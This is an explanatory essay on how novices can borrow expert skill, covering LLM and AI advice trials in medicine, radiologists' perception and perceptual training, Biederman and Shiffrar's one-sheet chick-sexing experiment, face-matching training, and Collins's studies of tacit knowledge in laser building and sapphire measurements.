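Doctors could consult diagnostic programs long before language models existed. In a 1999 study by Charles Friedman and colleagues, users entered a patient's findings into one of two such programs and received a list of possible diagnoses. Afterward, users' own lists included the correct diagnosis in 6 percent more cases. The gain was 9 percent for students, larger than for senior doctors. According to LeBlanc, such programs are limited because they depend on users to enter the findings, and users may already have misread or missed some.

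This problem is worse for laypeople. Andrew Bean and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios about everyday and urgent medical problems. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

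When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People using the same models named one in fewer than 35 percent of cases, which was worse than the control group. Using the models made no difference to how often people chose the right course of action.

Missing facts were part of the problem. Bean and colleagues found that the first message left out relevant information in 16 of the 30 conversations they sampled, although some people added more later. The scenario gave participants the facts, so they didn't have to notice the symptoms themselves. They may not have known which details mattered, or may have just typed as little as they would into a search engine.

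But incomplete descriptions can't account for most of the failure. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of the conversations, but people gave one as their answer only about half as often, because they had trouble picking the right suggestion out of several or did not take it up. The models in the trial already did very well when they had the whole scenario, so a more capable model would help only if it also asked for the missing details and made clear which possibility it ranked highest.

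Doctors can describe a case properly, but wrong suggestions can still mislead them. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those who received unaltered advice. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included practice in evaluating its output critically. In an earlier trial by the same group, doctors with similar training had scored much higher with a language model than with conventional resources, so the advice was useful when it was right.

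## Radiologists and dermatologists reading images

The doctors in those trials received most of each case in words. A radiologist first has to find the signs in an image, as a dermatologist does in a mole and a pathologist does in a slide of tissue. A student can learn in a minute that an early lung cancer may show up as a nodule, a small, round, whitish spot. But on a chest X-ray, overlapping ribs and blood vessels can hide a nodule or look like one. Perceptual expertise lets a radiologist see the nodule when a student who knows the same facts does not. In *How To Minimize Perceptual Error and Maximize Expertise in Medical Imaging*, Kundel attributes about half of radiologists' errors to perception, even when their equipment is adequate.

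### What a first glance contains

In 1975 Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed radiologists chest X-rays for a fifth of a second, too briefly for them to search the image. The radiologists still detected abnormalities with about 70 percent accuracy. Kundel and Nodine proposed that experts first take in the whole image and compare it with a mental template of a normal one, then look where the two differ.

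Eye-tracking results fit this account. Kundel and colleagues later found that radiologists looked directly at about two thirds of breast cancers within a second of seeing the X-ray. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* notes that less experienced readers have to examine most of an image to find the same things. Radiologists aren't better at searching in general, since Nodine and Elizabeth Krupinski found that they were no better than other people at finding the cartoon character Waldo in a crowd.

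### Telling better vision from more suspicion

A figure like "70 percent of abnormalities found" means little without the number of false alarms, so researchers report two figures. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal images that the reader calls abnormal, and specificity is the share of normal images that the reader calls normal. A reader who calls every image abnormal has a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of zero.

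A third measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), combines them. Suppose every image gives the reader some impression of how suspicious it looks. Abnormal images look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, so the reader has to choose a threshold and call everything above it abnormal. If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

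d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity, and z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the reader can't tell the groups apart. With a d′ of 1 and a neutral threshold, the reader classifies about 69 percent of each group correctly.

Suppose a reader looks at 100 abnormal and 100 normal images, first alone and then after someone hints that these patients may well have cancer.

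| | Abnormal images called abnormal | Normal images called abnormal | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60 | 20 | 1.1 |
| After the hint | 80 | 40 | 1.1 |
| A reader with better vision | 80 | 20 | 1.7 |

The hint raises detections by a third but doubles the false alarms. The reader gets 140 of 200 images right with or without it. The hint lowers the reader's threshold for calling an image abnormal without improving their ability to tell abnormal images from normal ones.

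Lowering it may still be worthwhile when a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm. But in breast screening only about 0.3 percent of women have cancer. Among 10,000 women, this hint would find six more cancers and cause about 2,000 more false alarms.

### Sensing that something is wrong without knowing where

Karla Evans and colleagues tested whether radiologists can locate an abnormality at first glance. In their early experiments, radiologists who saw mammograms (breast X-rays) for a quarter of a second could tell normal from abnormal ones with a d′ of about 0.7, while novices did no better than chance. In another version, radiologists saw the mammograms for half a second and also had to mark the abnormality on a blank outline of the breast. They still detected abnormalities, but their marks were no better than random.

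In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) showed radiologists an image of a single breast for half a second. The radiologists distinguished abnormal from normal with a d′ of 1.16. Some images showed the other breast of a woman with cancer, which had no visible sign of disease. Radiologists could tell even these from the breasts of healthy women, with a d′ of 0.59. They also did slightly better than chance with small patches of tissue that excluded the cancer.

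Dense breast tissue makes cancer more likely, but the radiologists were probably not just judging density, because their ratings of suspicion hardly correlated with other radiologists' ratings of density. Blurring the images so that only coarse structure remained reduced d′ from 1.06 to 0.26, which suggests that the information is in the fine texture of the tissue.

Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, extended the finding to mammograms that were taken before the women were diagnosed and that radiologists had originally reported as normal. The effect is small, though. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, again found that radiologists did better than chance and better than untrained people, but called the signal weak. The radiologists did not consistently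 do better when they could look for as long as they wanted.

Other researchers doubt that radiologists detect a visible cancer without any idea of where it is. Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, showed 12 experienced readers mammograms that contained at most one distinct mass. After a quarter-second view, readers who correctly reported a mass clicked exactly on it 35 percent of the time in fatty breasts, where masses are easy to see, and 11 percent in dense ones. Random clicks would have hit it about 4 percent of the time. Many misses landed close to the mass. A reader who sees nothing may also correctly guess that there is a mass and then click in the wrong place, which looks like detection without location. For dense breasts, Carrigan and colleagues found no more apparent detection without location than lucky guesses would produce.

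The two sets of results may concern different things. Some of the abnormalities in the earlier experiments were tissue distortions with no clear boundary, which are harder to point to than a mass. Carrigan and colleagues' argument also can't explain how radiologists respond to a breast that contains no visible cancer. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* concludes that there are probably two types of first impression, one with a location and one without.

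If a radiologist tells a novice that a mammogram looks abnormal but can't say where, the novice has nothing specific to check and can only take the radiologist's word for it.

### Looking, recognising and deciding

When a radiologist misses something visible, such as a nodule, a record of where they looked can suggest what went wrong. If they never looked near it, the search failed. A brief look suggests they didn't recognise it. If they looked at it for a long time and still called the image normal, they probably considered it and decided it was harmless. These categories are only approximate.

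Nodine, Kundel and colleagues found that when radiologists missed a lung nodule, they had looked at it long enough to recognise it in more than 70 percent of cases. Telling a novice to search the whole picture would therefore address only a minority of these errors. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of research on lung cancer, describes a comparison between people and a computer that scanned X-rays at random. For the first ten seconds, both covered about the same area and found nodules at about the same rate. After that, people covered more of the image, but this did not significantly change how many nodules they found.

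In a well-known study of looking without seeing, Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for nodules in five lung scans, each made up of hundreds of images. In the last scan, they inserted a dark picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, which faded in and out over five images. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that 20 of the radiologists did not mention the gorilla, although 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

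*Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes studies similar to the gorilla study in which radiologists missed unexpected findings that mattered medically, such as a large breast mass. The gorilla had no medical importance, and a dark shape is easy to ignore when looking for small bright ones. Noticing one abnormality can also make a radiologist less likely to notice the next, much as a familiar checkmate kept strong chess players from seeing a shorter one. A novice who is not searching for nodules could in principle notice something the expert missed.

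### Training perception in under an hour

The psychologist Philip Kellman and colleagues develop computer modules that teach people to classify images through many short trials. The learner sees an image, chooses a category, and is immediately shown the right answer. The program selects the next image based on how quickly and accurately the learner has responded. It stops showing a category once the learner has identified it correctly and quickly enough three times in a row.

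In *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* (2023), DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues, including Kellman, gave one of these modules to 20 undergraduates with no medical training. The students learned to recognise normal skin tissue and four kinds of disease in microscope images. After they answered on a diseased image, the program highlighted the diseased area. The training took 45 minutes on average and about 315 trials.

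The students then sorted new images into five categories without feedback and got 42 percent right, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In another test they saw each image for half a second and said whether it was normal. Their d′, which is 0 at chance, was 1.06 overall and 1.03 for images they had not seen before. It was still 0.68 when they said they were only guessing, so they had evidently learned something they could use but not report.

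A d′ of about 1 is also typical of radiologists glancing at mammograms, but this doesn't mean the students reached an expert's level in 45 minutes. The two groups saw different kinds of image, and abnormal skin tissue may be easier to spot. No untrained group took the same test, so some of the students' success may have come from differences anyone can see. In *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, for example, untrained people who saw chest X-rays for a fifth of a second detected 49 percent of the nodules, which was better than chance, and radiologists detected 64 percent.

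Students who needed fewer normal images to learn what healthy tissue looks like were later better at detecting disease, at least when they felt sure of their answers. How quickly they learned the diseases made no difference. This fits Kundel and Nodine's idea of a normal template, and DiGirolamo and colleagues suggest teaching the template directly. But quick learners may be better at such tasks for other reasons, and nobody in the study received extra training on normal images.

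Studies that tested people before and after training measure the gain more directly:

| Images | Learners | Training | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tissue | First- and second-year medical students | About 17 minutes | About 13% |
| Hip fractures on X-rays | Novices | Five sessions in one day | About 20% |
| Differences between X-rays | Novices | Four days | 10% |

Training carries over to new images to varying degrees. Novices who trained on scans for appendicitis reached 80 percent accuracy on new ones, and they found the same scans hard as expert radiologists did. In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, by contrast, part of the improvement applied only to the X-rays people had practised on, because they had learned the background of those pictures as well as the look of a tumour.

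We have much less evidence about how long the skill lasts. DiGirolamo and colleagues tested their students straight after training. In *Perceptual learning modules in undergraduate dermatology teaching*, Salava and Salmela (2022) followed 39 medical students who did modules before, during and at the end of a dermatology course. Their diagnoses became more accurate, but they were also taking the course, so we can't tell how much the modules contributed.

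According to *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, trainee radiologists typically learn rules instead, without seeing many examples of one problem together or finding out immediately whether they were right. Rules work well when one visible feature settles the matter, as with day-old chicks. In the skin images, however, two examples of the same disease can look very different, while parts of two different diseases can look nearly the same, so a teacher would struggle to write a rule for telling them apart. The modules also name each category and point to the diseased area, so the gains come from labels and pointing as well as exposure. These gains don't show that practice beats a good verbal rule in a fair comparison.

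### Reading scans with AI advice

A novice can borrow an AI adviser's answer without the training needed to reach it. Philipp Tschandl and colleagues found in 2020 that the least experienced clinicians gained the most from good AI support when diagnosing skin lesions, but that faulty support misled clinicians at every level, including experts.

An adviser can give an answer, mark a place on the image, or state a reason. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of adding a mark. In the experiment, 222 physicians reviewed chest X-rays with written findings and a diagnosis, and some of the X-rays also had a mark showing where the problem was. The mark raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points among doctors who weren't radiologists. Radiologists gained about 3 points, which could have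 been chance. All the advice was correct, so the experiment shows only how a mark helps people accept good advice.

In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested novices with an AI adviser that was sometimes wrong. In their first experiment, 336 medical trainees in China attended an hour's lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, then judged whether nodules in 30 lung scans were cancerous. Half of the scans showed cancer. Some trainees had AI help only in the workshop, some only while judging the scans, some both times and some never. The AI outlined the nodule, gave a probability of cancer and listed seven features, such as the nodule's size and density. It classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly (83 percent).

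| Accuracy on the 30 scans | Judging alone | Judging with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop without AI | 68% | 76% |
| Workshop with AI | 71% | 81% |

AI help clearly improved the trainees' accuracy, but even the best group scored slightly below the AI alone. The average trainee would have done better by copying every answer. The rates at which trainees disagreed with the AI show why:

| Average per trainee judging with AI | Workshop without AI | Workshop with AI |
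|---|---|---|
| Overruled the AI when it was right (25 scans) | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong (5 scans) | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Trainees caught about two thirds of the AI's errors, which is impressive compared with the doctors and students who were misled by wrong suggestions in written cases. But they may have found the five scans the AI got wrong fairly easy, since they got about two thirds of all the scans right without help. The workshop with AI taught them to reject fewer of its correct answers, but not to catch more of its errors.

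He and colleagues argue that it did both, because the trained group overruled more AI errors when the analysis counted the AI's answer as "cancer" only if it gave cancer a probability of at least 95 percent. But this stricter rule raises the number of AI errors from 5 to 13, judging by the reported sample sizes. Many of the added errors are probably cancers to which the AI gave a high probability below 95 percent, so a trainee who called one of them cancer was agreeing with the displayed probability rather than overruling it.

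AI help also changed the trainees' threshold, in the opposite direction from the invented hint. Trainees who had AI only while judging detected 71 percent of the cancers, compared with 79 percent for those who never had it, or about one fewer cancer in 15. Their specificity was higher, at about 80 percent compared with 57, and they were better overall at telling cancers from harmless nodules (d′ was roughly 1.4 compared with 1.0). Trainees who had AI both times did not have the lower detection rate.

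### What remains without the AI, and whether reasons help

A second experiment, with 240 other trainees, tested what they retained after AI help ended. One group had full AI help for the first 15 scans and none for the last 15. That group got 88 percent of the last 15 right, compared with 78 percent for a group that never had AI. Those scans were new to the trainees, so the difference counts as acquired skill.

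The comparison group had judged its first 15 scans without finding out whether its answers were right. The AI's answers were correct most of the time, so they worked much like the feedback in Kellman's modules. Human teachers who gave the right answers might have produced the same gain. The test came immediately after the training, so we can't tell from it how long the improvement lasted.

Another group saw AI output only in the workshop, where it showed just the outlined nodule and the probability of cancer. They got 82 percent right on the last 15 scans, about 5 points more than trainees without AI. He and colleagues describe this benefit as smaller than the one from the workshop that also listed features, but in accuracy the benefit of that workshop was only about 3 points. The two figures come from different experiments and different sets of scans, so they can't show that listing features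 does harm, but they give no sign that it helped. The trainees seem to have learned mainly from seeing nodules paired with probable answers.

An explanation can help a novice more when the novice can read the evidence it refers to. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) asked 4,302 people online to decide whether written radiology reports were normal or abnormal. Some had no help, some saw an AI's answer, and some saw an AI's answer with an explanation. The explanations improved performance. But a radiologist had already looked at the image and put the findings into words, so participants only had to understand the report.

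Marks and reasons can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Gaube and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on advice even when it was incorrect. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, ophthalmologists used a program that drew boxes around signs of diabetic eye disease. The program also drew boxes on healthy eyes that it mistook for diseased ones. An ophthalmologist can see that the tissue inside a box is healthy, but a layperson may take the box itself as evidence that something is wrong.

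However, experts don't always use advice better than non-experts. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* compared the two groups judging images of the oesophagus. When the AI was right, non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a wrong answer, while experts were more likely to abandon a right answer even though it matched the AI's.

Several novices together may also do better than one. He and colleagues calculated how groups of three trainees would have scored by majority vote. Groups of trainees who had AI both in the workshop and while judging would have got 89 percent of the scans right, compared with 83 percent for the AI alone. The trainees made different mistakes, so two of them could often outvote the third. Their disagreements with the AI must therefore have reflected some useful judgment, even though the average trainee would have scored higher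 by copying it.

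## Teaching laypeople to sex day-old chicks

Sexing day-old chicks at first seems as hard to teach with a rule as recognising diseased skin under a microscope, which looks too varied for a rule to sum up. Egg producers want to separate the sexes at hatching, because males eat feed and lay no eggs, but a rooster's comb only appears about a month later. In the 1920s, people in Japan found that newly hatched males and females differ in the bead, a bump the size of a pinhead inside the chick's vent (its rear opening). A Japanese school then offered two-year courses in recognising the difference.

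A sexer holds the chick in one hand, squeezes out its droppings, opens the vent with gentle pressure and looks at the bead for about half a second. Professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour this way with more than 98 percent accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that sexers say they have no idea how they decide in many cases, and quotes one who said of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

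### One sheet of instructions

The psychologist Irving Biederman had tried on and off for almost two decades to work out how the male chicks differed from the females in a published set of 18 pictures. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, describe how they learned the answer from Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks in 50 years. They watched him work and asked him to circle the part that mattered in each picture. He circled a bead in each, and when they compared the beads, they saw that the males' bulged outward, while the females' were flat or curved inward. They drew the shapes for Carlson, and he agreed that these showed the sex.

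They put this on a single sheet that took about a minute to read. The instructions were to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between or just above their ends for the bead. A male's bead looks round, like a ball or a watermelon, while a female's looks flat, or pointed like an upside-down pine tree.

Biederman and Shiffrar then recruited 36 students and faculty members who knew nothing about chick sexing. They sorted the 18 pictures twice, in different orders, without feedback on their answers. Between the two rounds, participants at one university read the sheet, while those at another did not. Five professionals, who had worked full-time for an average of 24 years, sorted the same pictures.

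The people who read the sheet improved from 60.5 to 84 percent correct, while the others fell from 59 to 54 percent. The professionals got 72 percent right. Biederman and Shiffrar did not assign people to groups at random, but both groups started at about the same level, so a difference between the universities is unlikely to explain the gain.

The pictures came from articles meant to show how much chicks vary, so they included many rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar therefore also weighted the scores by how often each type had occurred in a sample of 10,000 chicks:

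| | Each picture counts equally | Common types count more |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Laypeople after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

### Missing the same pictures

Laypeople could have improved without judging chicks the way professionals do. Suppose two groups each get seven out of ten pictures right. The picture-by-picture correlation between their scores is 1 if they miss the same three pictures and −0.43 if they have no misses in common, although the groups are equally accurate in both cases.

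For each of the 18 pictures, Biederman and Shiffrar compared the share of laypeople who got it right with the share of professionals who did. The correlation was 0.21 before the laypeople received instruction and 0.82 after, so the pictures they got wrong were now mostly the ones professionals got wrong. Their new scores correlated more closely with the professionals' scores than with their own from a minute earlier (0.63).

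The correlation after instruction could hardly have been higher. Two random halves of the professional group correlated at only 0.57 with each other, because the average of two or three people is not very stable. After a standard correction for this, even a group using exactly the professionals' method would be expected to reach only about 0.85. But 18 pictures are too few for precise estimates. The usual margins of error run from about −0.3 to 0.6 before instruction and from 0.6 to 0.9 after it.

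In a picture of a rare female type, the camera angle made an inward-curving bead look as if it bulged, and all five professionals called the chick male. This is the mistake we would expect if they judged by the bead's shape.

The professionals also knew more about their method than the stories of pure intuition suggest. They said they looked at the bead, and some described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none remembered a teacher showing them a simple diagram. They had learned by sexing live birds while an expert checked their answers. They also said they matched chicks to "types". One sexer counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard of more than a thousand.

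### Why the laypeople were not yet sexers

Biederman and Shiffrar worked out the rule from the 18 pictures, knowing which chicks were male, and then tested people on the same 18. The wording may therefore suit those pictures in particular, and a fairer test would have used new pictures. The sexers' own words, "round" and "pointy", came from live birds, which is some reassurance that the rule holds more widely. But the set had one or two pictures of each type, and chicks of the same type presumably differ too.

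The test also put the professionals at a disadvantage. None of them had ever seen a picture of a chick's genitals, and four of the five had retired. When a live chick is hard to classify, a sexer can vary the pressure and watch the bead change shape. Biederman and Shiffrar suspected that being unable to do this with a picture accounted for most of the gap between the professionals' weighted score of 84 percent and their usual accuracy at work. They thought it highly unlikely that the laypeople could have matched professionals in a hatchery, where they would also have had to hold the chick and open the vent correctly.

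The experiment also didn't measure speed or how long people remembered what they had learned. The sheet asked people to study the pictures carefully, while a sexer has half a second. The test came straight after the reading, so it can't show whether people would still have known what to look for a week later. In the terms used for other kinds of help, this is acquiring only in a weak sense, because people seem to have worked from memory (the sheet told them to turn it over before they began) but did not face new cases.

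The sexers estimated that they had needed 2.4 months on average to reach 95 percent accuracy. Ruby Sebree, a celebrated American sexer, reached that accuracy within weeks while sexing 1,100 birds an hour, according to Pacific Standard's *The Lucrative Art of Chicken Sexing* (2017). Most sexers reached their best accuracy, about 99 percent, in less than a year, but took several more years to learn the very rare types.

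The last few percentage points mattered because of how hatcheries paid. In the 1960s, one hatchery gave sexers a cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. A sexer there would have lost money below about 97 percent accuracy. At 90 percent, roughly the laypeople's weighted score after instruction, a sexer would have owed the hatchery $2.60 for every 100 birds.

After a minute's reading, laypeople could see much of what professionals see, but not enough to do the job. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types, with the important features marked, could shorten the later years of learning. This would resemble the training on labelled images that helps novices recognise diseased tissue.

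### When a sentence is enough

Biederman and Shiffrar think the rule was easy to teach because it depends on a kind of difference that people see easily. A bulge looks like a bulge from almost any angle, whereas a line's apparent length and curvature change with the viewpoint. People judge length and degree of curvature slowly and inaccurately, but they quickly see whether an edge is straight or curved. In something as complicated as a chick's vent, though, they don't know which edge to look at.

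Their other example is a set of seven tanks drawn from the side, four from NATO countries and three from the Warsaw Pact. A tank belongs to the Warsaw Pact if the back of its turret is completely rounded, and anyone who knows this rule can sort all seven. A rule that combines two features, such as six wheels on the ground and a curved hatch cover, is much harder to learn. But the turret rule has the same weakness as the chick sheet, because it has only been shown to work on the tanks in the drawing.

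A sentence of instruction can therefore replace a good deal of practice when the cue is visible, looks much the same from case to case, is always in a place the teacher can point to, and settles most cases without help from other cues. The absence of an outside force in a mechanics problem does not meet these conditions because there is nothing visible to point to.

Even a visible cue in a fixed place may be a poor guide to sex. In *A novel method for determining sex in late term gestational mice*, two people with little experience sexed 100 mouse fetuses from photographs. They were 96 percent accurate when they looked for a particular seam or opening, but only 62 percent accurate when they looked for a small dark spot. When they could use the whole photograph and several features, they were 99.5 percent accurate.

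Horsey thinks experts use separate features to sex a chick, rather than recognising it as a whole in a way that nobody could break down. He compares sexing to reading. Skilled readers feel that they take in a word at a glance, but when researchers asked people whether a word named a flower, they often said yes to "rows", which sounds like "rose". They must have converted the letters into sounds without noticing, so someone can use separate features and still experience only the result.

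Bird-watchers use the word "jizz" for the overall look by which they recognise a distant bird. Horsey tells of a crowd that gathered to see a wading bird whose jizz nobody knew. When it landed nearby, they saw it was a very common species that had lost its tail. They had evidently been relying partly on the tail to recognise the species, whether or not they could have said so.

In Horsey's account, instruction directs a novice's attention to the right place, and many repetitions then make the judgment fast and automatic. Someone who has just learned the cue still has to apply it deliberately, so Horsey does not think they are an expert yet. This would explain why people looked at chicks for centuries without learning to sex them, and why those who know where to look still need practice.

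### Which intuitions have a cue behind them

Some experts who can't explain their judgments have no valid cue to pass on. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, known for studying errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, known for studying skilled professionals, agreed on two requirements for trusting an intuition. The situation must contain cues that reliably indicate what is going on or what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it can be trusted.

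Chick sexers meet both requirements. The bead is a valid cue, experts check the trainees' birds, and sexers who disagree about a chick can cut it open and look at its sex organs. According to Kahneman and Klein, people who pick individual stocks meet neither, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already be reflected in it. A stock picker's rule would therefore be useless even if it were as clear and easy to follow as the one for chicks.

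These requirements help us judge whether an expert has something worth borrowing, but not how quickly a novice can borrow it. Chess masters also meet them, but their skill rests on tens of thousands of patterns, which a novice cannot learn quickly.

Kahneman and Klein also describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and compiled a list of signs, some new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the list, and the researchers turned it into a training programme. Kahneman and Klein say the programme spread widely but give no figures on whether new nurses who took it recognised infections sooner.

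Carlson likewise revealed his cue by circling it in actual pictures. An expert who can't explain the method in general terms may still be able to point to what matters in a particular case.

### The same approach with faces

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with chicks. The closest successor tested whether people could tell if two photographs of strangers show the same person, a task that passport officers and police do. In *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy*, Towler, Keshwa and colleagues (2021) taught novices to concentrate on the ears and on facial marks such as scars and freckles. An earlier study had found that professional examiners get the most information from these features.

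Their second experiment avoided the main weakness of the chick study, because the photographs came from different collections than the ones used to identify the features, and people saw different pairs before and after the training. The researchers assigned 121 people at random to one of three short courses, which took about five and a half minutes. One course taught the useful features, one taught features of little use, and one was about resolving conflicts. These are the results for clear photographs:

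| Course | Correct before | Correct after | Thought they had improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears and facial marks | 81% | 86% | 91% |
| Face shape and mouth | 81% | 74% | 86% |
| Resolving conflicts | 79% | 76% | 31% |

The useful course raised accuracy by 5 percentage points, compared with more than 23 for the chick sheet. Towler and colleagues estimate that this is about half of the professionals' advantage over novices, although they measured that advantage in a different study. One would expect a smaller gain here because ears and freckles are only some of the clues to a person's identity, while the bead alone is nearly enough to determine a chick's sex. The training helped people notice that two photographs showed different people, but not that they showed the same person. When one photograph was of poor quality, overall accuracy did not reliably improve.

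Carragher, Towler and colleagues found a similar gain of about 5 percent for masked faces after less than two minutes of training (*Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*, 2022).

The people who learned the wrong features became less accurate, yet they were almost as likely as those who learned the right ones to think they had improved. A novice evidently can't tell a good rule from a bad one by how helpful it feels. Someone has to check the rule against cases with known answers, as Towler and colleagues did.

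Even a good rule can make people overlook features it leaves out. The eye-tracking experiment in *The training–discovery paradox* (Ogunseye, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) found that people who had learned explicit identifying features looked at an object's other features 34 percent less often than untrained people did. They also tended to describe unfamiliar objects by the learned features that were missing rather than the features that were there. With chicks, this could matter for the rare types in which the bead's shape is unclear and a sexer has to go by something else. A novice who knows only the sheet would probably keep studying the bead.

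## Scientists copying a laser from written instructions

With one sheet of instructions, laypeople judged pictures of chicks about as well as professionals did, but in the early 1970s experienced physicists could not build a new kind of laser even from whole articles about it.

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how laboratories learned to build the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser. This laser uses gas at about ordinary air pressure, where an electric current tends to jump across in a spark instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory prevented this by sending very short pulses of current across the gas rather than along it. The laboratory had a working laser in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. Anyone who had built the simplest version once could build another in a few days.

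In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members, and later the North American scientists they had learned from. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. After the Canadians' success, every laboratory that built a working laser had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had someone who had spent time at one. Two attempts to learn from a go-between, who had all the details but had never built the laser, both failed.

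These physicists were novices only with this device. They already knew about lasers and electronics, so a layperson with the same articles would have been much further from success.

### What the articles left out

Some of the omissions were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done something, but never enough for others to do it. Rival laboratories answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about. The failure of the articles therefore doesn't, by itself, show that the knowledge was hard to put into words.

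Other omissions had nothing to do with secrecy. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes builders who had only a circuit diagram, which shows which parts to connect but not how long the wires between them should be. They put the heavy capacitor, which stores the charge for each pulse, on the bench and ran a long lead from it to the top electrode. A longer lead has more inductance, which slows the rise of the current, and their lasers did not work. People who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

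Instructions could also imply more precision than the laser needed. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A group that tried to do this found it impossible. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail in another that worked. Collins estimates that the laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to one another.

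The people who knew how to build the laser did not fully understand it either. One developer had four conflicting theories of how his version worked. Scientists copying the laser often failed on their first attempt even after a visit, and had to telephone or go back.

Contact with a working laboratory therefore did not guarantee success, and it may not have been strictly necessary. A British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians, with a more advanced design, so a strong group might eventually have invented the laser for itself. Better written instructions might also have helped. A later article included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, but one American laboratory that used it began by telephoning the authors to check the measurements. When Collins published his study, he did not yet know whether that laboratory's attempt had worked.

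### Measuring how long sapphire rings

In a later case, Collins could watch the missing knowledge change hands. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals, once set vibrating, keep vibrating for an extraordinarily long time. Physicists express this as a quality factor, Q. If a crystal vibrates f times a second, the size of the vibration halves in

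t = Q ln 2 / (πf)

seconds. The Moscow group reported a Q of up to 400 million. At 40,000 vibrations per second, the vibration would take about 37 minutes to halve. Western laboratories had never measured more than about 50 million, which corresponds to less than five minutes. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian figure, but mistakes in this experiment usually make Q too low, because energy leaks out through whatever holds the crystal.

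*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a Glasgow University group's attempts to repeat the measurement of sapphire's Q. Members of the group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist then worked in Glasgow for a week, but neither visit produced a high value. He returned in June 1999, and after another week together they measured a Q of more than 100 million.

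| Glasgow's earlier practice | The Russian physicist's practice | Easy to put in writing? |
|---|---|---|
| Pump air out for two and a half hours before each run | Halve the time and save the best vacuum for the final run | Yes |
| Hang the crystal from a long wire | Make the suspension as short as possible | Yes |
| Use steel piano wire | Use fine silk thread | Yes |
| Use a commercial laboratory grease | Use a trace of lard, or grease from the skin | The kind of grease, but not the exact amount |
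| Accept a value after a morning of similar results | Keep making tiny adjustments for days | Only roughly |

Most of this can be written in a few sentences, and some of it was already in print. A book by the Moscow group mentioned pork fat and had a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but readers could easily assume the drawing was not to scale. Before the visits, the Glasgow group had no way to tell which of the many details mattered.

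Some of the knowledge still depended on a trained eye. One Glasgow physicist could tell by looking at the band of grease on a crystal that there was slightly too little, but he couldn't say how much was right. The group had also learned how long to keep trying before believing a disappointing result. Collins suggests that scientists could convey some of this by publishing how many attempts a measurement took at first and how many it takes now.

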